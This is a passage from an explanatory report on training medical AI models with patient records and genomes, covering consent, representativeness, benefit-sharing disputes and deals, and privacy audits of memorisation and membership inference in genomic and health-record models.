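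The largest attempt to fill these gaps is All of Us. On 30 June 2026 NIH released data on more than 747,000 participants, including over 535,000 whole genomes and nearly 482,000 linked health records (NIH, 2026). NIH reports that 86% of participants come from groups that medical research has historically under-represented. But its definition of these groups includes women, older people and rural residents, so the figure is a poor measure of ancestral diversity. In a 2024 account of an earlier release, the programme's researchers reported that 77% of participants were from under-represented groups, by a similarly broad definition, while 46% were from racial and ethnic minorities. That is still far more diverse than UK Biobank, where 94.6% of participants are white.

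All of Us may find it hard to keep growing. *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the database was released while the programme's budget was being cut by 72%. Much of the programme's money came from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which set funding only until 2026.

### More records or better-matched ones

Delphi-2M was only slightly less accurate on the Danish population than on British volunteers. Shmatko and colleagues report an average ranking score across diseases, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, of about 0.67 in Denmark, compared with about 0.69 in a similar test on UK participants' later records. This is encouraging, since the Danish registries include people who would never have volunteered. But a model can rank people well even if every risk it predicts is too low. Denmark also resembles Britain in wealth, ancestry and medical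 practice, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in Nigeria.

Burkhart and colleagues studied intensive-care patients at three American health systems. At the University of Chicago, 55% of these patients were African American, compared with 12% at Northwestern. A model trained on Northwestern's data, the largest set with 65,756 stays, scored 0.776 on University of Chicago patients. A model trained on the University of Chicago's own data did better, scoring 0.801, with a third as many stays. Race is only one possible reason for the difference, because the hospitals also treat patients and keep records differently.

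When moved between hospitals, a conventional prediction method lost about three times as much accuracy as Burkhart and colleagues' model. Large models like theirs may lose less accuracy from unrepresentative data than older models do, though they still lose some.

Other tests show continuing gains from size. Epic's researchers found that CoMET's predictions improved steadily as the data and the models grew together, up to a billion weights. Developers often describe such gains with a formula like

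*L*(*D*) = *E* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *L* is the model's average error, *D* is the amount of data, *E* is the error that no amount of data would remove, and *B* and *β* are constants fitted to the results. If *β* were 0.3, roughly what researchers have found for language models, losing half the data would raise the removable error by 23%. Losing 5.6% of it, England's national opt-out rate, would raise it by less than 2%. The exponent for health records may be different, but with any similar value, the number of people who opt out matters much less than whether they differ from those who stay.

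Rare diseases are the main exception. A condition that affects one person in 100,000 would appear about five times in UK Biobank, 72 times in Apollo's data and 1,180 times in CoMET's, assuming it was as common in each dataset as in the population. Reweighting could not make five cases as informative as a thousand. Modelling common events in a single hospital takes far fewer records, as Burkhart and colleagues' local models showed.

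Developers can also get more from the records they already have. Many health-record models learn from one long stream that joins all the patients' histories, so a patient with 10,000 recorded events influences the model about a hundred times as much as one with 100. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, controlled this with a single number, *α*. If patient *i* has *M*ᵢ events to predict, that patient's share of the training is

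*M*ᵢ^*α* / Σ*M*ⱼ^*α*.

When *α* is 1, a patient's share of the training rises with the length of their record, and when it is 0, every patient has an equal share. Placidi and colleagues' best method raised F1, a score that combines the proportion of a model's alarms that are correct with the proportion of events it catches, by 9.3% without any new data. Part of the gain came from preventing the model from reading one patient's events as another's history. In four further tests where the comparison method also prevented this, F1 still rose by 8.2%. Even if a fair consent system produces a dataset with a balanced set of patients, the training method can therefore still give most of the influence to people with long records.

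### Models that need few individual genomes

AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, predicts how changing a single letter of DNA would affect gene activity. Its developers trained it on the standard human and mouse reference genomes and about 7,000 sets of laboratory measurements that show which stretches of DNA are active in which cells. People donated the cells and tissues for those measurements, but the developers did not need hundreds of thousands of individual genomes.

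In September 2026 DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, which contains predictions for all nine billion possible single-letter changes to human DNA. *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher at Exeter tested the predictions on the genomes of over 54,000 UK Biobank participants and found 22% more associations in the parts of the genome that do not code for proteins. The Atlas's scores draw on AlphaMissense, an earlier model whose developers used data on how common variants are in humans and other primates. People's genomes therefore contributed to the Atlas indirectly, as summary statistics.

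Two people's genomes are identical at about 99.9% of positions, so each extra genome mostly repeats data a model has already been trained on. One version of Nucleotide Transformer, a model that learns to fill in missing DNA, was trained on 3,202 human genomes from around the world, and another version of the same size was trained on the genomes of 850 species. In results published in a journal in 2025, the version trained on many species did as well or better on many tasks, including some on human DNA. The more useful variety therefore came from other species, whose genomes can be used without donor consent.

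Models like these cannot replace biobanks. They predict what a variant does to a cell, but a person's risk of disease also depends on thousands of other variants and on how the person lives. In 2023, researchers tested Enformer, a predecessor of AlphaGenome, and found that it often could not predict whether one person's variants would make a gene more or less active than it is in someone else. But a company that wants millions of genomes to train such a model should have to explain why it needs them.

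### Exclusion and distrust

Opponents of stricter consent argue that it harms the minorities it is supposed to protect. They say that if fewer people from these groups answer a consent request, the model learns less about them and their doctors get worse predictions. The evidence from Australia and the Netherlands supports the claim about response rates, and the polygenic scores show how serious the worse predictions can be. Others reply that minorities stay out of research because they distrust it, often with good reason, and that taking their data by default would add to that distrust.

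Radboud's figures can be used to roughly separate these explanations. The consent rate for patients born in Morocco was 29 percentage points lower than for those born in the Netherlands, with more refusals accounting for 17 points and more unanswered requests for 12. For patients born in Turkey, refusals accounted for 12 points and unanswered requests for 14. For those born in Syria, the figures were 5 and 25. Distrust may therefore explain much of the gap for Moroccan-born patients, but the Syrian gap looks more like a failure to reach people. The hospital's web page about consent was in Dutch and English.

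Many patients who do not answer would agree if someone asked them again. In early 2020, Radboud's staff telephoned patients who had not replied. Of the 363 who then gave a decision, 316 (87%) consented. Many had missed the question or believed they had already said yes. Lutomski and Manders do not break these results down by country of birth, so the gaps between groups might have persisted.

If Radboud had instead used an opt-out, counting silence as consent, it would have kept the records of 75% of its Moroccan-born patients and 92% of its Dutch-born ones. Moroccan-born patients would have been 82% as likely as Dutch-born patients to be in the data, up from 61%. An opt-out therefore narrows the gap, but only by including people who may not know they have a choice.

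A higher opt-out rate in a minority group does not necessarily mean greater distrust. In Understanding Patient Data's May 2026 poll, respondents from ethnic minorities were more aware of how the NHS uses data and more supportive of it on several questions, yet they were also more likely to say they had opted out. These self-reported opt-outs are only a rough guide, because women in the poll reported fewer than men, while official records show that women opt out more. Where a tribe is absent from the data because it refused, its own authorities made that decision, and improving the consent form would not address it.

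All of Us is the best evidence that consent and diversity are compatible. All its participants signed up, and it recruited many of them through community health centres and paid them a small sum for giving samples. This recruitment costs far more than an opt-out, which makes it vulnerable to budget cuts. But an opt-out can become less representative if people leave when they learn what is happening. In June 2021 the largest proportional rise in opt-outs was in Leicester, where most residents belong to ethnic minorities. The rate there more than tripled in a month. Citywide figures cannot show which residents objected, but a health service that relied on people not objecting would have had little time to persuade them to return.

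## Who profits, and what has been returned

All of Us pays participants a small sum for giving samples, but nothing more if a company builds a successful product with their data. Most donors are in the same position. Courts have generally refused to give them a share of what others earn, so benefit-sharing depends on what people can negotiate, preferably before they give samples or data.

### Courts and contracts

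In 1976 surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, grew a cell line from it, which the university patented in 1984. A biotechnology company gave Golde shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that Moore did not own his cells once they had left his body, so he could not claim part of the proceeds. The judges worried that scientists would otherwise face lawsuits over material whose history they did not know. But they ruled that doctors must disclose their research and financial interests to patients, and let Moore sue over Golde's failure to do so.

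The families in *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* (2003) had children with Canavan disease, a fatal brain disorder, and gave a researcher tissue, money and help in finding other families. He identified the gene, and the hospital patented it and charged for tests. A federal judge in Florida rejected the families' claim to own the tissue or the discovery, but allowed them to argue that the hospital had unjustly enriched itself. The two sides then reached a settlement that let scientists looking for a cure use the gene without paying, while the hospital continued to collect royalties from clinical tests.

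An American appeals court took a similar view of records when it rejected Matt Dinerstein's case against Google. The judges wrote that a claim "cannot be based solely on a defendant's gain" (quoted in Anandan, 2026, *Your Records Trained the Algorithm. What Did You Get Back?*).

Patrick and Sharon Terry have two children with pseudoxanthoma elasticum (PXE), which damages the skin, eyes and blood vessels. In 1995 they founded a charity, PXE International, which collected samples from affected families and released them only to researchers who agreed in advance to share the rights to any discovery. Scientists found the gene in 2000, and the resulting patent listed Sharon Terry as a co-inventor. The charity could then influence who licensed the gene and what a test cost. The Terrys had leverage that a patient with diabetes lacks, because PXE is rare and nobody else had a comparable collection.

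In the same year, the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international association of geneticists, urged companies to give between 1% and 3% of their annual net profit to healthcare or humanitarian work. At a minimum, it wanted researchers to tell all participants what they had found. Researchers still do not do this routinely. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed requiring the clinical researchers it funds to send participants a plain-language summary of the results, unless they could justify not doing so.

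### What companies have paid, and to whom

Customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe paid for their own tests, and most agreed to let researchers use the results. In 2018 the drug company GSK bought $300 million of 23andMe's shares and became its exclusive partner for four years in finding drug targets. GSK paid another $50 million in 2022 to extend the partnership by a year, then $20 million in 2023 for a non-exclusive one-year licence. The $300 million bought part of the company, so only the $20 million is close to a price for data. Divided among the roughly 11 million customers who had agreed to research, it would have come to less than $2 each, but customers received none of it.

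23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The drug company Regeneron agreed to buy it for $256 million (The Washington Times, 2025), but a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won with a bid of $305 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Wins Approval of $305 Million Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025), the sale included the genetic data of more than 13 million people. The price was about $23 a person, though it also covered the brand and a working business.

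23andMe customers could withdraw from research, delete their data and ask the company to destroy their stored samples. By June 2025 about 1.9 million had asked for deletion, according to the company's interim chief executive. OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) reports that the buyer promised to keep the deletion option. Five states objected that their genetic privacy laws required the company to get each customer's opt-in consent to the sale, according to MedTech Dive, but the judge approved it on 27 June. Customers could keep their data out of the sale by acting in time, but they had no claim to part of the price. Even if they had held a written promise of future revenue, they would probably have had to wait for payment with the company's other unsecured creditors.

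In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking her, and laboratories around the world still use the HeLa line that came from them. In 2021 her estate sued Thermo Fisher, a laboratory supplier that sells HeLa products, for unjust enrichment, the claim that had survived in *Greenberg*. The company settled in August 2023, and Novartis later settled a similar case. The terms are confidential, so other families cannot use them to estimate what such a claim is worth.

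An earlier agreement with the Lacks family dealt directly with data. Scientists published the HeLa genome in March 2013 without consulting Henrietta Lacks's descendants, who share parts of it. After they objected, NIH agreed to place the sequence under controlled access and to include family members in the group that reviews requests. The family received no money under the agreement.

Variant Bio, a drug-discovery company in Seattle, studies populations that genetic research has neglected. It has pledged their communities 4% of its revenue, and 4% of its value if it is sold or listed on a stock exchange. A share of revenue is safer for communities than a share of profit, because a young company may make losses for years and can often choose how to account for its costs. The share of the company's value would pay communities if a larger company bought Variant Bio before it had sold anything,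 as often happens to start-ups.

A dispute over DNA samples supplied without such promises shows their value. In October 2019 Stellenbosch University in South Africa demanded that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large British genetics laboratory, return samples from African donors. Whistleblowers had alleged that Sanger had used African data without the proper agreements to develop a gene chip, a device that reads selected points in the genome, and planned to commercialise it. Sanger denied any wrongdoing. Returning the samples would not have settled who had rights in the chip, just as deleting records does not settle who has rights in a model trained on them. *Trust Is Not the Problem* (2026) argues that African mistrust of biobanks is a rational response to past exploitation and weak governance, and calls for binding benefit-sharing.

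### One per cent of $100 million

Suppose a company trains a model on the data of 500,000 volunteers, earns $100 million a year from it and returns 1% of that revenue:

0.01 × $100,000,000 = $1,000,000 a year

$1,000,000 / 500,000 people = $2 each.

The sum per person depends heavily on how many people supplied the data.

| People in the training data | A collection of about this size | Each person's yearly share of $1 million |
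|---|---|---|
| 650 | The Havasupai tribe | $1,538 |
| 500,000 | UK Biobank | $2 |
| 7.2 million | Apollo | 14 cents |
| 118 million | CoMET | Less than 1 cent |

Finding half a million people, checking who they are and sending them money each year could easily cost more than $2 a person. Raising the share to Variant Bio's 4% would give each person $8, which is still very little. The original $1 million could pay for a screening programme or several research posts if it were kept as a common fund. So individual shares make sense for small groups whose data is hard to replace, while large collections need a collective return. The Havasupai settlement came to about $17,000 for each of the 41 people paid, but it was compensation for an alleged wrong, so it doesn't show what their data would sell for.

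### Other ways to return value

A one-off payment at enrolment avoids the cost of tracking participants down each year. Participants keep the money even if no product succeeds, but they get nothing extra if one does. Shares let them profit from a successful product but can end up worthless, as LunaDNA members' shares did when the company closed.

A community fund can spend money on things no individual could buy, such as a clinic. The main difficulty is deciding who belongs to the community and who controls the money. A tribe with its own government has an answer to both questions, but the patients of a hospital chain that operates in 21 states don't.

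Free products appeal to patients. When the drug company Roche signed a research deal with deCODE in 1998, worth up to $200 million, it promised Icelanders free access to any medicines that resulted. Such a promise costs a company nothing unless the research produces a medicine, and then it helps only people who need that medicine. Free access suits an AI model better than a drug, because the developer pays only for computing and support to serve one more hospital.

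In return for access, UK Biobank mainly asks for data. It charges researchers access fees but makes no general claim on their inventions, so a company that finds a profitable drug owes it no royalty. Companies must, however, return the data they generate, and UK Biobank has used this rule to get them to pay for measurements it could not afford. Sequencing all its participants' genomes cost £200 million. Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson paid half, and in exchange could use the data for nine months before other researchers.

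Sovereign AI, a British government-backed programme, has awarded IMU Biosciences £1.57 million, about £20 a sample, to measure immune cells and molecules in 80,000 UK Biobank blood samples. EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026) reports that IMU plans to return the results to UK Biobank for other approved researchers to use.

Returned data benefits science without anyone having to estimate its price, and it makes the collection more useful to the next AI developer. Participants benefit only if someone uses the data to improve care at a price their health service can afford. The return rule also suits measurements better than models, because returning a trained model's weights would mean handing over the product, which few companies would accept.

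Public bodies can ask for equity or discounts instead. Sensyne Health, a British company, gave several NHS trusts shares and promised them royalties in exchange for access to de-identified patient data. By 2022 it was running out of cash and the shares had lost nearly all their value. A discount is less risky, because a hospital benefits as soon as it uses the product. If the NHS spent $20 million a year on the imaginary company's product, a 10% discount would save it $2 million a year, twice the value of the common fund. The NHS would have to check that the company had not raised the starting price to offset the discount.

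The European Health Data Space secures none of this, because access bodies may charge only enough to cover their costs. Anandan describes an elaborate system for reusing health data that Europe has "priced at cost". Low fees help universities and small companies, but they would also let a firm earning billions from a model pay no more for the data than one earning nothing.

Research capacity is the slowest form of return and perhaps the most durable. From 2012 to 2022, NIH and the British charity Wellcome spent about $176 million on H3Africa, which paid for African-led genetic studies, biobanks and training. Scientists with their own laboratories and computers can build models for local patients and don't have to accept as many of an outside company's terms.

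### Why nobody can price a single record

It might seem fairer to pay people according to how much their data improved the model. The simplest measure is the difference between the value of the model with a person's record and without it. If *v*(*D*) is the value of a model trained on dataset *D*, person *i* contributed

*v*(*D*) − *v*(*D* without *i*).

Removing one person's data from a large dataset has almost no effect on a model's error. With a scaling exponent of 0.3, which roughly fits language models, losing one person out of 500,000 raises the removable error by 0.3/500,000, or 0.00006%. Training the same model twice from different random starting points would change its error by more than that. Measured this way, each person's contribution would appear negligible, although the model could not exist without their combined data.

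The measure also fails when two records contain the same information. For example, a model worth $100 might need the record of at least one patient with a rare disease. If two such patients, Ana and Ben, have joined, removing either record leaves the model's value at $100, so each patient appears to have contributed $0.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by imagining that people join one at a time. It averages what each person adds over every possible order of joining:

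*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(everyone before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(everyone before *i*)],

where *n* is the number of people and the sum covers all *n*! orders. If Ana comes first she adds $100 and Ben adds nothing, and if Ben comes first the reverse is true. Each therefore gets $50, which is a sensible answer.

It is hard to compute. An exact calculation requires training a separate model on every possible subset of the people and measuring each model's value. For n people there are 2ⁿ subsets, so twenty people would require just over a million models. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed estimating the value of training data from a sample of the possible orders in which the data could be added, but even that involves training a model many times, which is impractical for a large foundation model.

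Even with enough computing power to calculate Shapley values, people would still have to decide what should count as value. A calculation that includes only patients' records attributes all the revenue to patients and none to the engineers, the computing costs or the doctors who wrote the notes. These groups would have to bargain over how to divide the money. Payments based on Shapley values would also go disproportionately to people with unusual records, so a large payment could reveal that someone has a rare disease.

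Valuing a whole group's data is more realistic than valuing each patient's. Developers can train a model with and without one hospital's data and compare the results, though the data may add less than the hospital hoped. When Burkhart and colleagues pooled data from three health systems, their average score barely rose. Such a comparison could help a negotiator divide money among three institutions, but not among their patients.

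### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund is an attempt to share benefits without tracing the value of any particular piece of data. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on it in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024. It covers "digital sequence information", mainly the DNA sequences of plants, animals and microbes in public databases, which a company can use without handling the organism. Larger companies that benefit from such data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, regardless of which sequences they have used. At the revenue rate, a company with $100 million in annual revenue would pay $100,000 a year. At least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

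Payment into the fund is voluntary, and almost nobody has paid. Anandan reports that the fund had received $6,000 before the biodiversity summit in Yerevan in October 2026, against an expected $1 billion a year. He concludes that benefit-sharing can work for data, but not when it "asks politely". The fund only opened in 2025, so it is early to call it a failure. But he is probably right, since a company that pays voluntarily takes on a cost that its competitors avoid. National laws that made payment compulsory would remove that disadvantage.

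The decision includes AI among the sectors that should pay into the fund, but the fund doesn't cover human data. The convention rests on each country's sovereign rights over its natural resources, and in 1995 its members confirmed that human genetic resources were not included. There was good reason to exclude them, since a government that owned its citizens' genomes as it owns its forests could sell access to them without their consent. But nobody set up another system for human data. A large company would be expected to contribute if it trained a model on the genomes of many species, as one version of Nucleotide Transformer was, but not if it used only human genomes.

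International benefit-sharing rules may cover a virus in a patient's blood sample, but they do not cover the patient's own DNA. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, treats access to pathogens and benefit-sharing as equally important, although WHO members are still negotiating the details.

### Governments as negotiators

Health data became a diplomatic issue in 2026. On 11 September, the ELSI Friday Forum, an online seminar on the ethics of genomics, discussed the sale of UK Biobank data on a Chinese platform, after three approved institutions had broken their access agreements, and public opposition to a multibillion-dollar agreement. The organisers saw both disputes as signs that consent forms and controlled access are not keeping up with the scale and geopolitics of genomic research.

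Several African governments were then arguing with the United States about data and health aid. After dismantling its aid agency in 2025, the US government began offering countries individual health agreements. By 1 July 2026, 34 countries had signed, 25 of them in Africa, according to the Center for Policy Impact's *Extractive Bilateralism*. The agreements mainly concern disease control and aid auditing, and AI training is not their stated purpose. But they exchange access to a population's health data for money on a far larger scale than any biobank has.

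Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) examined seven agreements. The aid ranged from $124 million over five years for Liberia to $1.8 billion for Nigeria. Six of the seven governments committed to negotiating broad data-sharing arrangements, mostly for five to ten years, but 25 years for Rwanda. The wording could cover individual patients' records, including HIV status. Liberia and Mozambique have no comprehensive data protection law, so patients there may never learn that anyone has looked at their records.

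Separate agreements cover samples of new and dangerous pathogens, with related data. Zimba (2026), in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*, reports that at least nine countries agreed to send these to the US government within five days of a request. The government may pass them to up to ten American organisations. If a treatment results, the country that supplied the sample must pay for it, and American domestic needs take priority.

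Some governments got better terms. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) compared seven pathogen agreements with the American template. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda improved the section on benefits and won the right to know who receives their samples, but their agreements no longer limit the number of recipients to ten. Nigeria and Uganda also secured acknowledgement in publications. Even these agreements fall far short of what African countries are seeking at the World Health Organization. They want manufacturers to sign binding contracts to set aside 20% of relevant products during an emergency, half as donations and half at cost.

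Kenya signed a $1.6 billion health deal but refused to negotiate on specimens, according to *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* (Jerving, 2025). The agreement still contains extensive duties to share data. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026) argues that these duties raise basic questions about privacy and consent. A Kenyan court suspended the transfer of health data within days of the signing, after a consumer group sued.

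Zimbabwe's government turned down an American offer of $365 million for health. A spokesman said that under the deal the country would supply "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no assurance of receiving the products. The American embassy disputes the government's account of the offer, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Disputes Zimbabwean Govt's Recent Account On $365 Million Health Deal* (2026). After the refusal, American health programmes in Zimbabwe were due to end in September. They had helped the country treat more than 95% of people living with HIV, the ambassador said in allAfrica's *U.S. to End Health Funding in Zimbabwe After Rejected Deal* (2026). Ghana also rejected the data terms and will go without the money, according to allAfrica's *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal* (2026).

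Zambia also refused at first, but got a different result. In October 2026 its health minister announced a five-year programme worth $3.6 billion, of which the United States would provide $1.5 billion. He said the clauses on specimens and individual health data had gone. Zambia has minerals that the United States wants, and Human Rights Watch describes a leaked draft that tied the health money to a separate minerals agreement. So Zambia may have had more to bargain with than Zimbabwe did, or it may have given something else in return. None of these outcomes depended on the data's value for research.

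South Korea's government is instead asking a million of its own citizens to donate health and genetic data by 2032, for purposes that include a Korean medical AI. It first recruited people who were having health checks, then opened the project to everyone in October. Ordinary participants receive a reward worth 50,000 won (roughly $35), according to Lee Tae-hyung (2026) in the *Herald Business*. If all million received it, the rewards would total 50 billion won, compared with the roughly 660 billion won the government plans to spend on the project by 2028.

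The appeal is mostly to patriotism. Cho Min-kyu (2026) of ZDNet Korea quotes Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, comparing data donation to the late-1990s campaign in which Koreans handed over their gold during a financial crisis. Bae Ok-jin (2026) of the *Electronic Times* reported that the first data, on about 120,000 people, opened to researchers in November. The health minister has called the collection a public asset and said its benefits should return to the people. That return would be easier to rely on if companies using the data had to offer Korean hospitals a lower price.

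### Inducement, solidarity and exploitation

Ethics committees worry that payment can become an undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people ignore the risks. The physical risk of giving data is small, but the risk to privacy can last a lifetime and is hard to estimate, so a poor person might well accept money now for a harm that comes much later. Two dollars a year is very unlikely to have this effect, and $35 probably is too. Payments that continue only while someone stays in the database are more troubling because people lose money if they withdraw, a problem that a single payment at enrolment avoids.

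Modest payments might make the data more representative, since people who volunteer without pay tend to be richer and healthier. But people who need the money would then carry more of the privacy risk.

Threatening to take something away is different from offering something new. A volunteer who declines $35 is no worse off than before, but a government that declines a data agreement and then loses money for HIV treatment is much worse off, and so are patients who had no part in the decision. Such a threat is closer to coercion than to inducement, and the size of the aid package makes it worse.

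Others fear that payment would weaken solidarity. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social scientist Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood discourages people who would have given it freely. But Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of blood donation in 2013 and found that most rewards brought in more donors. Blood is an imperfect comparison, because a health record may be copied indefinitely and used for purposes the donor never hears about.

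A deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative if one side takes nearly all the gain because the other could not bargain. 23andMe's customers got the ancestry reports they had paid for, and many were glad to help research. But they could not negotiate over GSK's money, and few could have predicted the sums involved. Solidarity among patients does not make the deal fair, because the company has accepted no matching obligation.

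Companies reply that the data was worth little until they spent money on it, and that a levy would discourage useful products. Even a 1% share of revenue would take a fifth of the profit of a firm with a 5% profit margin. That is a reason to start payments only above a certain level of sales, as royalty contracts often do, but a weak reason for returning nothing from a successful product.

Discounts and common funds address most of these worries because they don't tempt any individual to take a risk, and the donation remains a gift. But whoever negotiates the deal may keep the benefit. According to Anandan, the Mayo Clinic supplied a start-up with heart recordings from 2.8 million patients, took an equity stake in it and did not tell the patients. John Moore's doctor had a duty to disclose his financial interest before using Moore's cells for research, but a hospital that trades de-identified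 records for shares generally has no such duty under American federal privacy law.

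## What trained models reveal about the people in their data

American rules on de-identified records assume that removing identifiers from a file protects the people in it. That protection is less certain when a developer trains a model on the file and shares the weights. Under HIPAA's Expert Determination method, an expert considers only expected recipients, but anyone may receive weights posted online, and nobody can tell what else those recipients know about the patients.

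Anyone who has a model's weights can query it without limit, see the exact probabilities behind each answer and train it further, and no custodian can log or stop the queries. Removing names does not help if the model reproduces an unusual series of diagnoses that points to one patient. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical brain-scan generator, released by a company, that answers a generic request with a near-copy of a real patient's scan. The anatomy is distinctive enough that someone might trace the scan to the patient. Safe Harbor requires a hospital to have no actual knowledge that its de-identified records could identify anyone, so proof that a model reproduces such records could undermine the hospital's reliance on that rule. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider the law on this point uncertain.

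### From pooled DNA to trained models

Geneticists faced a version of this problem before modern AI. In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that they could detect a person's DNA in a mixture even if that person had contributed only 0.1% of it. Their method also worked on the tables published with genetic studies, which list how common each variant is among, say, 1,000 people with diabetes. One participant shifts each frequency by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, but always towards their own DNA, and over hundreds of thousands of variants these shifts add up to a detectable signal. Anyone who already had a person's DNA could therefore find out whether that person was in the diabetes group.

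NIH responded by restricting public access to such tables, then reopened most of them in 2018. The right level of caution is still in dispute. All of Us generally withholds counts below 20. In a March 2026 comment included in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, the American Society of Human Genetics argues that researchers should be free to publish even variants seen in a single person, because the measured risk is very low and rare variants are often the medically important ones.

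Membership inference means working out whether a given person's data went into a statistic or a model. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) applied the idea to trained models, which tend to give more confident predictions for records in their training set than for similar new ones. The attacks only required sending queries and reading the answers, so keeping the weights secret is not a complete defence. If the training data came only from patients with one disease, a successful attack reveals the person's diagnosis.

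### Memorised DNA

*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of memorisation in such models, which used no patients' genomes. The team trained four models that predict DNA sequences on 1,000 sequences of 256 letters, with separate runs for random letters, the bacterium *E. coli*, yeast, and a benchmark set of gene-control regions. Into each training set they mixed 100 invented sequences of 64 random letters. A quarter of these appeared once, and the others appeared 5, 10 or 20 times. Because the letters were random, a model could not use biological patterns to complete them.

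Nemecek and colleagues then gave each model the start of an invented sequence and tested whether they could recover the rest. They also ran a membership test on ordinary training sequences. A score of 0.5 on this test is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Weights | Invented sequences recovered after 20 copies | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer built for the study | 12.9 million | 88–100% | 0.72–0.76 |
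| HyenaDNA | 14.2 million | 18–40% | 0.73–0.74 |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 12–15% | 0.71–0.74 |
| Evo | 7 billion | 100% (about 69% with random training data) | 0.70–0.79 |

When the rest of the training data was real DNA, Nemecek and colleagues recovered every invented sequence from Evo, including those that appeared only once. They had trained it by adjusting a small number of added weights, which might be expected to limit memorisation. Repetition had a much larger effect on the small transformer, where recovery rose from 8–12% of sequences that appeared once to nearly all of those that appeared 20 times. Removing duplicates from training data is therefore an obvious precaution. It has cut the copying of training text by ordinary language models about tenfold, but nobody had evaluated it on genomic training data.

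A model can pass one test and fail another. The invented sequences were hard to recover from DNABERT-2, but it predicted them far better than new DNA, so it had retained something about them. HyenaDNA's low recovery rate is not very reassuring, because the model may simply have learned very little. Its predictions of new DNA were worse than giving each of the four letters equal probability.

These results show a risk with small training sets, and Nemecek and colleagues accept that memorisation may change at the scale of a biobank. Unlike random letters, most 64-letter stretches of human DNA are the same in nearly everyone, so recovering one reveals something personal only if it contains an unusual variant. Identifying someone through a genealogy database takes a few hundred variants. Nobody in this study extracted close to that many, though a person whose genome did leak could not replace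 it.

### Audits of health-record models

With health records, it is harder to tell whether a model has memorised a patient's data or learned general medical patterns. A model can predict insulin for a patient with diabetes from general patterns alone, without revealing anything private. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC's hospital records. They chose three kinds of sensitive diagnosis (infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness), removed the codes directly related to them from each patient's record, and had the model continue the record many times.

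Given only demographic facts such as age and sex, the model was little better than chance at ranking patients with sensitive diagnoses above those without them, scoring between 0.55 and 0.62. Given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, it scored between 0.72 and 0.75. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged every patient for whom a sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the model's continuations of the record. The demographic prompts produced no flags. The 50-code prompts produced 202 flags for mental illness, 72% of them correct, and 162 for substance abuse, 58% of them correct.

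Some of the model's predictions were medically sound. One record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had a short emergency visit, and 31% of the model's continuations included alcohol abuse. Tonekaboni and colleagues treated this as a failure because nothing in the record pointed to alcohol. But heavy drinkers fall more often, so the model may have learned a crude generalisation about similar patients rather than a fact about this one. The closest matches to real records were also harmless, because they were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results.

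Comparing patients in the training set with similar patients outside it gives a clearer answer. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using a 49.5-million-parameter model they trained on 228,508 MIMIC patients. In their first test, the model had to reproduce 100 consecutive events from a patient's record. When given a long stretch of the preceding record, it was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for training patients than for the others.

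Stibbe and colleagues' second test concerned depression. They chose 300 training patients and 300 others who had the diagnosis, and prompted the model with just enough of each record to distinguish it from every other record in the training set. At the best point in training, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others. The model had evidently learned who tends to be depressed, but knowing that a patient was in the data gave an attacker no advantage. However, the prompts were short, so the model might have stopped generating before it reached a diagnosis that came much later in a record.

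For the third test, Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record, which medical knowledge could not predict. The model's score for recovering the label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others, so it had memorised a little about the group but not enough to identify a given patient's label reliably. When they deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly. This shows that the audit can detect strong memorisation, so not finding it in the large model is some evidence that it was absent.

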